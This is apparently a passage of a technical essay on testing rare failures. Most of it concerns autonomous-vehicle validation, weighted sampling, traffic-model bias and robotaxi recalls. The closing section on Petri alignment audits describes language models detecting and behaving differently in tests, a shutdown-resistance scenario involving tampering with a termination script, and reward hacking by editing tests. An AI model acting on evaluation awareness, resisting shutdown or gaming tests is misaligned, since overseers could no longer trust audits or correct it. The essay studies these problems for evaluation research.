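In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues replaced the fixed mixture with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts itself to earn more reward. The network learns to set the probability, at each moment, that the most dangerous nearby vehicle makes its adversarial move. The criticality calculation still determines which vehicle and which move.

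The network gets no reward for causing crashes as such. A drive without a crash scores zero, and a drive with a crash scores

−W₁ × W₂,

where W₁ is the drive's weight under the probabilities that the network is learning, and W₂ is its weight under the probabilities that produced the training data. The network therefore does best when crashes have small weights. This makes the estimate less variable, so the tester needs fewer tests.

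Ordinary reinforcement learning failed at a related task because crashes are so rare that nearly all the training data is uninformative. If every other vehicle is far away, for example, nothing they do in the next time step will change the chance of a crash. Feng and colleagues call such a step uncritical. Their method, dense reinforcement learning, removes uncritical steps from the training data and joins the remaining steps together.

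In one generated crash, for example, a vehicle cut in ahead of the test car and made it brake. After 28 uncritical steps (2.8 seconds), another vehicle changed lanes and caused the crash. Removing those steps puts the two decisive moves next to each other, so the network can more easily learn that the first led to the second. In the main motorway experiment, the method removed 99.78% of the steps, and 95.7% of drives contained no critical step. The test still simulates every drive in full.

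Feng and colleagues proved that removing uncritical steps leaves the direction of learning unchanged on average and never makes it noisier. In practice, they approximated which steps were uncritical by estimating the chance of a crash over a short period, such as the next second. The network could therefore fail to learn about a danger that takes longer to build up.

Feng and colleagues collected the training data with a fixed rule, under which the selected vehicle makes its adversarial move 1% of the time. When they tried letting the network choose the moves in its own training drives, the estimated crash rate was too low, as in the example of the unrecognised danger. The network's score could improve if it stopped making a move that leads to crashes with large weights, because those crashes would disappear from the training data.

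### Measured savings

The table gives the number of tests needed for a 30% margin of error:

| Setting | Plain sampling | Weighted sampling | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-lane motorway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100-fold |
| Three-lane motorway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940-fold |
| German roundabout | 8.91 million | 3,760 | 2,370-fold |
| Real car, motorway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000-fold |
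| Real car, urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000-fold |

On the two-lane motorway, the car crashed in 0.32% of the adversarial tests, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the overall crash rates matched. Feng and colleagues also report matching rates for each type of crash and matching distributions of impact speed. This evidence is limited because the 234 million ordinary drives used for comparison contained only about 37 crashes, too few to check some of the four crash types precisely.

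For the track tests, Feng and colleagues used a Lincoln sedan running Autoware, an open-source driving system. The car drove on real roads at two sites in Michigan while a computer added virtual traffic. The car received the virtual vehicles' positions by radio, and the team drew the vehicles into its camera view, so it could take part in simulated crashes without damage.

The team used a simpler traffic model on the tracks because the one built from recorded driving would still have required around 10,000 laps. The much larger savings there therefore don't show that the method works better with real cars. The plain-sampling figures are also calculated, since 25 million laps of a 4-kilometre circuit would be 100 million kilometres. The experiment shows that weighted testing is practical with a physical car, but its crash rates apply to the simplified traffic.

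### The most likely failure and the total failure rate

Adaptive stress testing also combines reinforcement learning with a probability model, but it searches for the most likely failure. At each step, the program chooses a disturbance, such as a pedestrian's acceleration or an error in a sensor reading. Its reward is the logarithm of that disturbance's probability, so an improbable disturbance earns a lower reward than a probable one. A run that ends without a failure receives a large penalty, which typically depends on how far it was from failing.

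Adding the logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the program is looking for the sequence that maximises

Σ log p(uₖ | sₖ), subject to the system failing,

where uₖ is the disturbance at step k and sₖ is the situation at that step. The result is a specific case that an engineer can replay and fix. The search also needs less from the probability model than importance sampling does. If the model understates every failure by the same factor, the most likely one is still the same.

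However, the most likely failure may account for little of the total risk. Suppose one sequence of sudden braking causes a crash with probability 1 in 100 million, while there are a million slightly different ways for a neighbouring car to cut in and cause a crash, each with probability 1 in a trillion. Together, the cut-ins are 100 times as likely, but adaptive stress testing would still favour the braking sequence.

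In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a network to control eight vehicles. It received a reward of 20 for a crash and nothing otherwise, so it had no incentive to produce likely scenes. In one scene, three vehicles surrounded the test car and caused a crash. Such a scene may expose a fault, but an engineer can't tell from the search how much the fault matters.

The same adaptive search can both find failures and estimate their rate if it records the probability of every choice it makes. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (2022) does this for sequences of decisions by extending the cross-entropy method, which VerifAI uses to steer its samples towards failures. With the weights applied, a sample full of deliberately caused failures can still give an estimate of how often they occur in ordinary use.

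### When the traffic model is wrong

The weights can correct for the test's sampling, but not for errors in the traffic model that supplies p. For example, a lorry might drop its load once in 10,000 encounters, and the vehicle under test might fail in half of those cases. If the traffic model's rate for dropped loads is one in a million, the estimated failure rate will be 5 in 10 million instead of 5 in 100,000. Running more tests will narrow the estimate's margin of error but won't correct this bias.

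If the model gives an event zero probability, the event's weight is also zero. A tester could put a truck towed backwards into every other simulation, and even if the car hit it every time, the crashes would add nothing to the estimated crash rate. The crashes would still appear in the test logs, which is an advantage over a filter that prevents the simulation from running, but a tester who looked only at the final rate would miss them.

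Feng and colleagues define "unbiased" as agreeing on average with their simulated ordinary traffic. They also argue that this simulation can represent real-world safety because they built it from recorded driving. That argument is much too strong for rare events. Their 2021 motorway model uses only recordings made in daylight on dry roads, at speeds of 20 to 40 m/s. Its vehicles never brake harder than 4 m/s², although the UN's reference driver can brake at 6 m/s². An emergency stop by the vehicle ahead therefore has a probability of zero.

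The 2021 paper describes a move with zero recorded frequency as impossible, but the move may only be missing from the data. The recordings contain about 14,000 lane changes. If these were a random sample, a kind of lane change that never appears among them could still make up as many as one in 4,700 of all lane changes, at 95% confidence. A tester could repeat the calculation with this upper limit in place of zero. If the estimated crash rate rises sharply, the data are too limited to support the original figure.

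### Checking simulated traffic against real traffic

Feng and colleagues checked their traffic model by simulating about 20,000 kilometres of driving and comparing speeds and the gaps between vehicles with the recordings. The distributions were very similar, while those from two standard traffic models looked unnatural. But by their figure, American drivers have about one motorway crash every 770,000 kilometres (479,000 miles), so 20,000 kilometres of realistic traffic would probably contain no crash at all. The check shows that the model reproduces ordinary driving, but the estimated failure rate depends on rare moves.

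Yan, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Learning naturalistic driving environment with statistical realism*, aimed to model dangerous events accurately too. Their model, NeuralNDE, learns from recorded paths how vehicles respond to one another. A conflict critic and a safety mapping network refine how it generates dangerous events. They wanted the model to be accurate across the whole distribution of traffic, which is the right standard for a model that supplies importance weights.

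To check a model against this standard, a tester needs records of real crashes and near misses from the same kind of road, and these should be different from the records used to build the model. If a modeller adjusts the simulation until it produces the recorded number of crashes, a matching crash rate is no longer independent evidence. A better check would be whether the model also predicts something it was not adjusted to match, such as impact speeds or crashes at another junction.

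In the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, a public contest for traffic models, each model receives about a second of recorded traffic and generates 32 versions of the next eight seconds. Its score depends on how probable the real continuation's speeds, distances and other measures are, given their spread across the 32 versions. This rewards a model for giving realistic chances to several possible futures, such as turning or going straight.

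A good score in this contest is still weak evidence about rare events. If a model generates some event once in a million continuations, the event has about a 0.003% chance of appearing among the 32 versions of a given scene. The score will hardly change if the model makes the event a hundred times rarer than it really is, but every importance weight for that event will then be a hundred times too small. Recorded scenes also contain very few collisions, so a model that never generates one loses little of its score.

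### "Reasonably foreseeable and preventable"

A law can set a cut-off for which events count, instead of weighting them by their real frequency as importance sampling does. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping at up to 130 km/h. Under paragraph 5.1.1, an active system "shall not cause any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable". The paragraph gives no frequency above which a collision counts as foreseeable.

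A tester who turns this wording into a fixed limit on frequency can miss a large risk made up of many small ones. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds of preventable collision, and the situation behind each arises once in 100 million kilometres. If the tester treats anything rarer than once in 10 million kilometres as unforeseeable, the test will include none of these situations, even though together they arise once every 100,000 kilometres. Importance sampling would count them all if the traffic model contains them.

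The argument for a cut-off is that an average can hide an unacceptable failure. Suppose a system meets a cyclist who has strayed onto the motorway once in 50 million kilometres, and always hits them. Weighted by frequency, these collisions add very little to the crash rate, and the manufacturer could offset them by preventing a few more rear-end collisions. Under the regulation, improvements elsewhere do not excuse a foreseeable and preventable collision. A cut-off also depends less on exact probabilities, because an error in the traffic model matters only if it moves an event across the cut-off.

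Beyond its best-known phrase, paragraph 5.1.1 also requires the system to avoid any collision that it can safely avoid without causing another, with no condition that the collision be foreseeable. A tester who discards every unforeseeable scene would therefore apply a looser standard than the regulation. The condition that the collision be safely avoidable raises the same difficulties as the avoidability filters used with STRIVE.

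The wording has been stable so far. In May 2026, the United Kingdom proposed amending the paragraph but keeping the test of foreseeable and preventable collisions, according to *UN R157* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations. Countries were still discussing other amendments to the regulation in September.

A broader successor is also coming. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully automated driving (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The package includes a draft regulation numbered 185. In a notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave countries six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and could take effect at the end of January 2027. Another proposal prepared for the June vote would exempt lane-keeping systems from No. 157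 if they already have approval under the new regulation.

The new rules rely less on fixed tests with pass marks, according to negotiation records in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). They rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, monitoring after release, and a safety case, which Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. The system must perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver. Draft guidance on GlobalAutoRegs would let manufacturers choose how to make that comparison, provided they explain their method and select and interpret any data on human drivers appropriately.

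A weighted crash rate could be part of such a safety case, and the monitoring could help to test the traffic model behind it. If the model predicts one dangerous cut-in by another vehicle every 1,000 kilometres, but cars on the road record one every 300, the model understates cut-ins by a factor of more than three. The manufacturer can then correct the weights before many crashes have happened. The rarest events take far longer to check, because even a large fleet seldom records them.

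## Real crashes and robotaxi recalls set beside generated tests

Crash records are too few to show how often the rarest events happen, but they can show what kinds of event a test generator leaves out. In *Synthetic vs. Real*, Song, Bensoussan and Mousavi compared 282 real collisions of self-driving cars in California with 1,049 simulated ones from DeepScenario, the dataset whose scenes Wu and colleagues asked language models to judge. The real collisions come from reports that companies must file with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within ten days. The researchers left out 67 early reports that were hard to read and 254 in which a human was driving. The simulated collisions come from a program that searched for dangerous situations by varying the surroundings of a virtual car running Apollo, the driving system from the GoMentum track tests.

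Only five attributes were available for both sets: weather, lighting, road surface, road conditions and type of collision. These are some of the results:

| Share of collisions | California | DeepScenario |
|---|---|---|
| In clear weather | 86.5% | 50.8% |
| In rain | 5.0% | 49.2% |
| In daylight | 62.8% | 50.4% |
| In unusual road conditions | 3.2% | 0% |
| Rear-end | 63.5% | 41.4% |
| Sideswipe | 17.4% | 34.6% |
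| Vehicle and pedestrian | 0.4% | 10.1% |

DeepScenario's designers used rain and sunshine equally, and day and night equally, which explains why a much larger share of its collisions than of California's happened in rain. The collisions were also split almost equally across these conditions, so neither rain nor darkness seems to have made the virtual car much more likely to crash. The simulator may not have reproduced their effects on sensors and tyres. DeepScenario's lead author told the researchers that the simulator had noticeable faults, and that a collision could throw a car into the air.

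Of the 282 real collisions, nine happened in unusual road conditions, including two in construction zones and two on roads with holes or deep ruts. DeepScenario has no scenarios with such conditions because its simulator could not model roadworks or holes. This limitation kept roadworks out of the tests just as a realism filter would have, though nobody had judged roadworks unrealistic.

The pedestrian figures are harder to interpret. DeepScenario produced many collisions with pedestrians in the rain, while the California data contained none. But a kind of collision that makes up 0.5% of the total would be missing from a sample of 282 about 24% of the time. The real figures also depend on when and where companies chose to drive. If they kept their cars off the road in heavy rain, few collisions could happen then. Song and colleagues could not correct for this because the companies' test arrangements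 are not public.

The researchers also measured how much each simulated collision differed from the most similar real one. They converted each collision's five attributes into a list of numbers and removed duplicates, which left 24 distinct combinations in DeepScenario and 40 in the California reports. Seventeen of the 24 exactly matched a real combination and the rest were close, so the researchers concluded that DeepScenario's collisions resemble real ones.

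This comparison checks only whether each simulated collision resembles a real one, but a tester worried about missed failures needs to know whether each real collision has a simulated counterpart. By the same count, 23 of the 40 real combinations had no exact match in DeepScenario. The attributes are also very coarse. A robotaxi's collision with a pickup being towed backwards could appear in these data as an ordinary rear-end collision on a normal road, matching thousands of others.

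### Unlike ordinary driving but like real crashes

A test can look nothing like everyday traffic and still closely resemble a real crash, because the two have different distributions. Bayes' rule connects them. For any feature x of a scene,

p(x | crash) = p(crash | x) · p(x) / p(crash).

Suppose a tester has 100 million short traffic scenes, of which 100 contain a crash. A car leaves the road in 20 of the crashes and in 1,000 of the other scenes. Leaving the road therefore occurs in about 1 in 98,000 scenes overall, but in 1 in 5 crashes. If a learned prior applies a penalty of −log p, the penalty for leaving the road is about 11.5 when the prior is fitted to all traffic and 1.6 when it is fitted to crashes. The first prior describes ordinary traffic correctly, but it discourages a common feature of crashes.

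STRIVE has this problem because it penalises vehicles for leaving the road, and Rempe and colleagues counted fewer departures from the road as evidence of realism. In *RCG*, Stoler, Yang and colleagues (2025) don't penalise an attacking car for leaving the road when they measure realism, because vehicles in real crashes often do.

Real-world Crash Grounding (RCG) replaces the scoring rule in two existing generators, CAT and SEAL, which alter recorded traffic to endanger the car under test. Stoler and colleagues started with about 1,000 surveillance videos of crashes and used vision software to estimate each vehicle's path. After discarding unclear videos, unavoidable collisions and clips that showed too little of the lead-up, they had 144 scenes containing 385 road users involved in accidents. They labelled each road user's manoeuvres as safe, neutral or unsafe, according to whether they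 made the situation better or worse.

The researchers then trained a neural network to represent driving behaviour as a list of numbers, with similar behaviours getting similar lists. They first used a large set of ordinary recordings, which a program labelled by comparing the danger in the recorded scene with the estimated danger if the driver had carried on at the same speed. They then adjusted the network using the crash videos.

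To generate a test, a separate traffic model proposes 32 paths for the attacking car. RCG keeps the six that come closest to the car under test, then chooses the one most similar to known unsafe behaviour. This table gives the results, with the last column averaged over seven sets of scenes:

| Generator | Test cars that completed its scenes | Distance from recorded accelerations | Success of cars trained on its scenes |
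|---|---|---|---|
| CAT | 32.1% | 0.291 | 36.8% |
| CAT with RCG | 39.2% | 0.281 | 40.4% |
| SEAL | 33.2% | 0.160 | 39.8% |
| SEAL with RCG | 39.1% | 0.117 | 42.8% |

RCG's scenes caused fewer cars to fail, but cars trained on them drove better. The improvement was only three or four percentage points, and results often varied by several points between training runs. The crash videos seem to have helped, because when Stoler and colleagues left them out, cars trained with SEAL and RCG succeeded only 38.4% of the time, slightly worse than with SEAL alone.

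Ordinary driving still limits RCG in two places. The 32 candidate paths come from a model trained on everyday traffic, so the crash data can only influence which of them is chosen. The acceleration distance also compares the attacker with ordinary recordings, so a perfect copy of a real crash could score badly. Stoler and colleagues call this distance a rough proxy and also look at how the vehicles collide. Compared with SEAL alone, RCG produced more near misses and glancing impacts, and fewer cases in which one car drove straight into the other.

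### Reading the recall reports

Crash videos mostly show mistakes by human drivers, but robotaxis can fail in other ways. The best public record of those failures is the recall reports that companies file with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Most of the recalls discussed here concern Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Waymo owns all the affected cars, so a recall usually means a software update or a limit on where the cars may drive.

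No recall can be traced to a realism constraint, because companies do not publish which tests they ran. Waymo left the cause blank or marked it "not reported" in all six of its filings discussed here, although it often explained the fault elsewhere in the filing. Recalls also show only the failures that got past testing. If a simulated test exposes a fault and engineers fix it before release, no recall follows, so these filings can't show how often testing succeeds.

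We can still judge whether a constraint would have excluded the situation if a tester had used it. The table gives our judgements for four constraints. The first is Scenic's default that vehicles face the direction of traffic. The second is a learned prior fitted to ordinary recordings, assuming the prior can represent every object in the scene. The third is a filter that keeps only crashes a reference driver would avoid, and the fourth is a plausibility rating by ordinary drivers.

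| Situation | Default heading | Learned prior | Avoidability filter | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickup towed backwards at an angle, 2023 | Yes | Probably | Possibly | Possibly |
| Pedestrian thrown in front of a robotaxi, 2023 | No | Probably | Probably | Possibly |
| Utility pole in an alley, 2024 | No | No | No | No |
| Chains and gates across the road, 2022–24 | No | No | No | No |
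| School bus with its stop arm out, 2025–26 | No | No | No | No |
| Flooded road, 2026 | No | Possibly | No | No |
| Motorway roadworks and closed lanes, 2026 | No | No | No | No |
| Police officer directing traffic, then hidden, 2026 | No | Possibly | Unclear | No |

Half of these situations would pass all four.

### The pickup in Phoenix

The towed pickup is the clearest example of a situation that realism constraints could exclude. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes how, on 11 December 2023, a tow truck was driving straight ahead in a central turning lane, pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so that it stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind in that lane struck the pickup. The tow truck didn't stop, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed, and nobody was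 hurt.

The cars' software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. A vehicle normally goes where its wheels point, but the pickup stayed at a constant angle to the truck instead of lining up behind it.

Scenic's default heading excludes such a vehicle, and the earlier calculation showed that even a tester who lets 1% of cars face any direction would rarely generate it. STRIVE's equations of motion would probably exclude it too, because they stop cars from sliding sideways. That is sensible for a car moving under its own power, but a tow truck can pull a vehicle at an angle the vehicle could never hold by itself. A feasibility rule can therefore reject a real case if it assumes that every vehicle moves under its own power.

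An alert driver would probably have slowed down or moved over, so an avoidability filter should keep this scene. But the UN reference driver used in CARS brakes only when a slower vehicle ahead moves sideways towards it. The pickup was already in the lane, so the reference driver might have hit it too, in which case the filter would have discarded the scene as unavoidable.

Waymo called the situation "exceptionally rare", which is probably right for any single car. But the recall covered 444 vehicles, and the closed-lane recall of November 2026 covered 4,488. If each car drives as far as before, the larger fleet will meet any given rare situation about ten times as often. The second collision also shows that failures can cluster. Every car had the same fault, so one badly towed pickup could endanger every Waymo car that came up behind it.

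### Poles, chains and gates

On 21 May 2024, a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole while pulling over at low speed in a Phoenix alley. A pole in an alley is realistic, but the collision required an unusual combination of conditions. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) lists them. The pole stood within the road's boundaries, and the map showed no hard edge between it and the drivable surface. The software had given the pole a low damage score. The pole was also in the car's intended path, and nothing else nearby would have made the car steer away.

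If each condition held in one in ten encounters with poles, independently of the others, all four would hold in one in 10,000. A tester who varied one condition at a time, as SemanticAdv does with attributes, would never find the failure. Two of the conditions concern the car's map and software. A realism check on the scene can't detect them, so the tester has to search for them by running the real system with its real map.

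Placement rules could still cause trouble here. If a library puts poles only on the pavement by default, programs that rely on that default will never place one in the road.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) concerns collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. NHTSA asked about seven that occurred between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo disclosed nine more, the last in December 2024. None caused an injury. Waymo had already identified such barriers as a weakness before the agency began investigating, so the remaining work was mostly fixing the problem.

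All four constraints would allow a chain across a driveway, but several of the generators described earlier could not produce one. STRIVE models only cars and trucks, and the ScenicRules menu contains only manoeuvres by vehicles and pedestrians. Measuring how realistic the generated traffic is will not reveal that all fixed obstacles are missing.

### School buses

American drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm extended. Waymo's cars sometimes stopped or slowed for the bus and then drove on while the arm was still out. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the fault came from an interaction between a feature that made the car wait for the bus and another that made it avoid blocking priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release in August 2025 changed how the car predicted other road users'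 intentions, and after that the software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way and should move.

The second feature had been in the software before August without causing this behaviour, so a school bus test passed by the older version would have given no evidence about the updated version. Testers would have had to rerun the test after the update and continue the simulation long enough to see the car set off.

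They would also have needed to count more than collisions as failures. Waymo knew of 12 citations but no collisions, so a search that looks only for crashes would have recorded every one of these encounters as a success. STRIVE's search, for example, would find no collision in a scene with a parked bus and an empty crossing.

Waymo finished updating the cars on 17 November 2025, but the school bus violations continued. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, among others. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the fix was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the query covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after the fix. In one of 19 violations that Austin's school district documented, a car stopped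 briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

The district had asked Waymo to stop operating at the times when buses pick up and drop off children. Topka, who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, emailed the company to ask whether it would. Wilson (2026) reports in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* that Waymo declined. Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026.

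Wilson also describes a violation in which a remote operator in Michigan misidentified a school bus. A simulation of the driving software alone can't reproduce that failure, however realistic its bus is, because the operator made the mistake after the car requested help. The tester would have to include the operator, or at least a model of how often operators give wrong answers.

### Roadworks and closed lanes

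Roadworks are just as ordinary. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs closing a motorway ramp and into planned construction zones, five of them on the same day. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. In its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo attributes this to the cars failing to recognise the construction zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the motorway, or both.

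In the second reason, as in the school bus fault, a reasonable rule overrode a more important one. A scene containing only cones would not expose it. The tester would have to add a competing hazard, such as a slow truck in the open lane, and the cones and the hazard would both have to appear when the car chooses its lane. Cones and slow trucks are common, so a realism constraint would allow the combination, but the number of pairs grows quickly. With 50 kinds of object or event there are 1,225 pairs, before the tester varies any distances or speeds.

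Waymo updated all the affected cars by 29 June. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo then had eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. In a separate incident, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic with a rolling roadblock, and drove briefly onto the shoulder. California barred the cars from its motorways, and Waymo then suspended motorway driving across the country. In late November, its recall of all 4,488 vehicles still had no permanent remedy. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), the company reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane events.

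It isn't clear whether the autumn incidents had the same causes as the spring ones. Still, both school buses and roadworks caused trouble again after the company had made a fix. In such cases, the tester no longer has to imagine the situation. It is more useful to start from the recorded incident and vary it, as Fremont and colleagues did with the car that their detector mistook for three. The tester could change the spacing of the cones, the type of sign, the lighting and the surrounding traffic. Because the original incident really happened, the tester can justify fairly wide ranges around it.

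### The flooded road

Waymo had a model that could generate flooded streets before one of its cars drove into a flood. The company announced this model, the Waymo World Model, in February 2026. It is based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that creates interactive virtual worlds, and it produces both camera images and laser-scanner data for simulated driving. A model like this can draw on much more than a company's own driving logs, so a flood can be within its support even if no Waymo car has recorded one.

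On 20 April 2026, a Waymo car with nobody inside reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross and then "proceeded at reduced speed", according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The recall covered 3,791 vehicles. As an interim measure, Waymo restricted where and when the cars could drive if faster roads were at raised risk of flooding.

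The car detected the water but responded to it wrongly. A realistic image of a flood is enough to test detection, but to test the decision, the simulation must also represent the water's depth and its effect on the car, because a shallow puddle and an impassable flood can look alike from above the surface. The test also needs a rule for the correct response, and that rule must require more than slowing down for water, which this car did.

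A test on a flooded residential street might not have revealed the defect, because Waymo described it as affecting higher-speed roads. Nothing public shows whether Waymo used the World Model to test how its cars respond to floods, or what the results were if it did. The defect therefore shows only that being able to generate a situation does not guarantee a safe response to it.

### Failures that unfold in stages

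Waymo's other November 2026 recall followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car obeyed the officer's signals, but then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, Claims Journal reports. Waymo completed a software update on 6 November. A test for this fault needs more than one image, because the officer is visible in one frame and hidden in a later one, and the correct action depends on remembering the earlier frame. A learned prior might generate both frames but make them inconsistent, for instance by removing the officer from the scene once they are out of sight.

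The crash with the longest chain of events involved Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The robotaxi braked but struck her. Its software then misclassified the impact as a side collision, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres). Cruise recalled 950 vehicles the following month to change how they respond after a collision.

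An avoidability filter could easily have hidden this failure. If a reference driver would also have hit the pedestrian, the filter discards the scene at the first impact. But the software made its worst decision after that impact, when the car had stopped and could have stayed where it was. A simulation that ends at the first collision would also miss that decision, even without a filter.

The speed of the first impact also matters, but a yes-or-no filter ignores it, as in the earlier example of the stopped truck. The same would apply to a collision NHTSA is examining, in which a Waymo car struck and injured a child near a school in January 2026 (NHTSA, *ODI Resume*, 2026).

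A likelihood penalty would also make a search less likely to find the Cruise sequence, because the penalty adds up over the stages. Suppose a driver ahead hits a pedestrian in one of every 10 million scenes, the pedestrian lands in front of the robotaxi in one of 20 such crashes, and the robotaxi misclassifies the impact one time in 10. The whole sequence then has a probability of one in 2 billion, and a search that favours probable events will almost always select something else.

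The tester can avoid this by starting the simulation later. If each run begins with the robotaxi stopped and a person lying under it, the failure appears in one run in 10. Multiplying that rate by the estimated probability of reaching that starting point, one in 200 million, gives the same overall figure as before. The estimate may be poor, but the software fault will show up within a few dozen runs.

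## Petri and audits of language models that should look like real use

A language model can infer from a conversation's wording that it is probably staged, and may then behave differently. This evaluation awareness gives testers a further reason to care about realism. It doesn't arise with driving software, which brakes or fails to brake based on its sensor data, without judging whether a pedestrian is real.

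Petri is an open-source tool that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, released in October 2025. It runs alignment audits, which look for behaviour such as deceiving users, evading oversight or helping with harmful requests. Each audit uses three language models. An auditor sets up a situation, a target responds to it, and a judge scores the target's behaviour from the finished transcript.

The tester starts by giving the auditor a short seed instruction. *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* (Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger, 2026) reprints one that tests whether the target will resist a shutdown. The auditor writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), including a rule that the target must permit shutdowns for updates. It then gives the target a series of small coding tasks and, after a few of them, inserts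 an alert that a newer model is ready and that a script will soon terminate the target. The target has permission to edit that script, and the judge checks whether the target tampers with it.

In a Petri audit, when the target model issues a command, the auditor model makes up the computer's reply. In Anthropic's original design, the auditor can also create new tools for the target, or roll the conversation back and try another approach. A tester can therefore set up almost any situation with a paragraph of English, without the maps and vehicle models that limit driving tests. But the auditor has to invent every file and error message, and any of them can reveal to the target that it is being tested.

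### How an unrealistic audit hides failures

Unrealistic images mostly cause false alarms. An unrealistic audit can also cause false confidence. Suppose the target misbehaves at rate a when it takes a situation to be real, and at rate b when it suspects a test. It suspects a test in a share w of audits, and in a share v of the same situations in real use. The audit's failure rate minus the real one is then

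[w·b + (1 − w)·a] − [v·b + (1 − v)·a] = (w − v)(b − a).

If a is 10%, b is 1%, w is 80% and v is 5%, the audit finds misbehaviour 2.8% of the time, but the real rate is about 9.6%. Running more audits will not reduce this difference.

The gap disappears if w equals v, which is the aim of making audits realistic. It also disappears if a equals b, because the target's suspicions then don't affect its behavior. If b is larger than a, perhaps because the target treats a test as a game, the audit will overstate the danger.

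### The realism classifier

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added a realism classifier, a language model with written instructions that checks each of the auditor's actions before the target sees it. If an action looks too implausible, the classifier sends it back to the auditor to rewrite.

The classifier is meant to flag faults in how the scenario is staged, such as a user who behaves oddly, tool results that contradict each other, or an obviously planted opportunity to misbehave. It should not flag clues that come from the task itself, such as the target having unusual authority or conflicting goals, because the seed is meant to test them. Anthropic acknowledges that the boundary is not always clear and that the classifier sometimes flags too much or too little.

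Anthropic also rewrote the seeds by hand. The new versions use specific names and places, drop wording that implied nobody was watching, and make the opportunities to misbehave subtler and introduce them later. Across the Claude models tested, the median drop in evaluation awareness was 37.2% with the classifier alone, 21.7% with the new seeds alone and 47.3% with both. If the two changes worked independently, we would expect about 49% of the original awareness to remain (0.628 × 0.783), which is close to the observed 52.7%.

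These figures count only transcripts in which the target stated its suspicion. The developers had repeatedly adjusted Petri to reduce such remarks, so the drop may overstate the improvement in realism. Anthropic expected unstated awareness to fall too, but had no firm evidence of how much.

Most kinds of misbehaviour were about as common as before, but several models took fewer drastic actions that nobody had asked for. Anthropic's researchers read the transcripts and found that some targets had missed or ignored the subtler opportunities. A tester who saw only the scores might have credited those models with restraint.

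### Comparing audits with real transcripts

Kissane and colleagues measure realism with the realism win rate, which does not rely on what the target says. They show a language model judge two transcripts, one from an audit and one from real use, and ask it to rank them by realism. The win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks the audit as more realistic. If the judge could not tell them apart, we would expect a win rate of about 50%.

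They tested this on coding tasks designed to tempt the target into reward hacking, which here means tampering with a test instead of fixing the code. In each of five scenarios, the user asks the target to repair a program without changing its tests, but one test is impossible to pass. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the auditor, target and judge, and the real transcripts came from the first author's use of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

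Standard Petri audits had a win rate of 4.6%. When the auditor could copy from a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the rate rose to 32.8%. The judge flagged audits as "too clean" much less often, but flagged inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a larger codebase is harder for the auditor to keep track of. The target's rate of reward hacking did not change significantly.

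### Problems with the win rate

A judge's errors can distort this measure, as with the language models that judged driving scenes. Two judges, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, compared ten audits with ten real conversations in both orders. Both favoured whichever transcript came second. Putting the audit second instead of first raised its win rate by 30 to 43 percentage points with Sonnet and 7 to 9 with Opus.

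Even after averaging over both orders, the audits' win rates were 28% to 45% with Sonnet as the judge and 4.4% to 7% with Opus. When the same judges scored each transcript alone from 0 to 10, every audit had a lower average score than every real conversation. Choosing between transcripts by those scores would have given the audits a win rate of 0%, so the higher rates came from the judges' poor comparisons, not the audits' realism. A target sees only its own conversation, so the separate scores may be closer to its position, although nobody normally asks it whether the conversation is real.

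The win rate also depends on which model judges. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had each target judge its own audits. Standard audits had a win rate of 3% with Claude Opus 4.7 and 66% with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. An audit can't be more realistic than real use, so a rate above 50% means the judge is wrong about what real use looks like.

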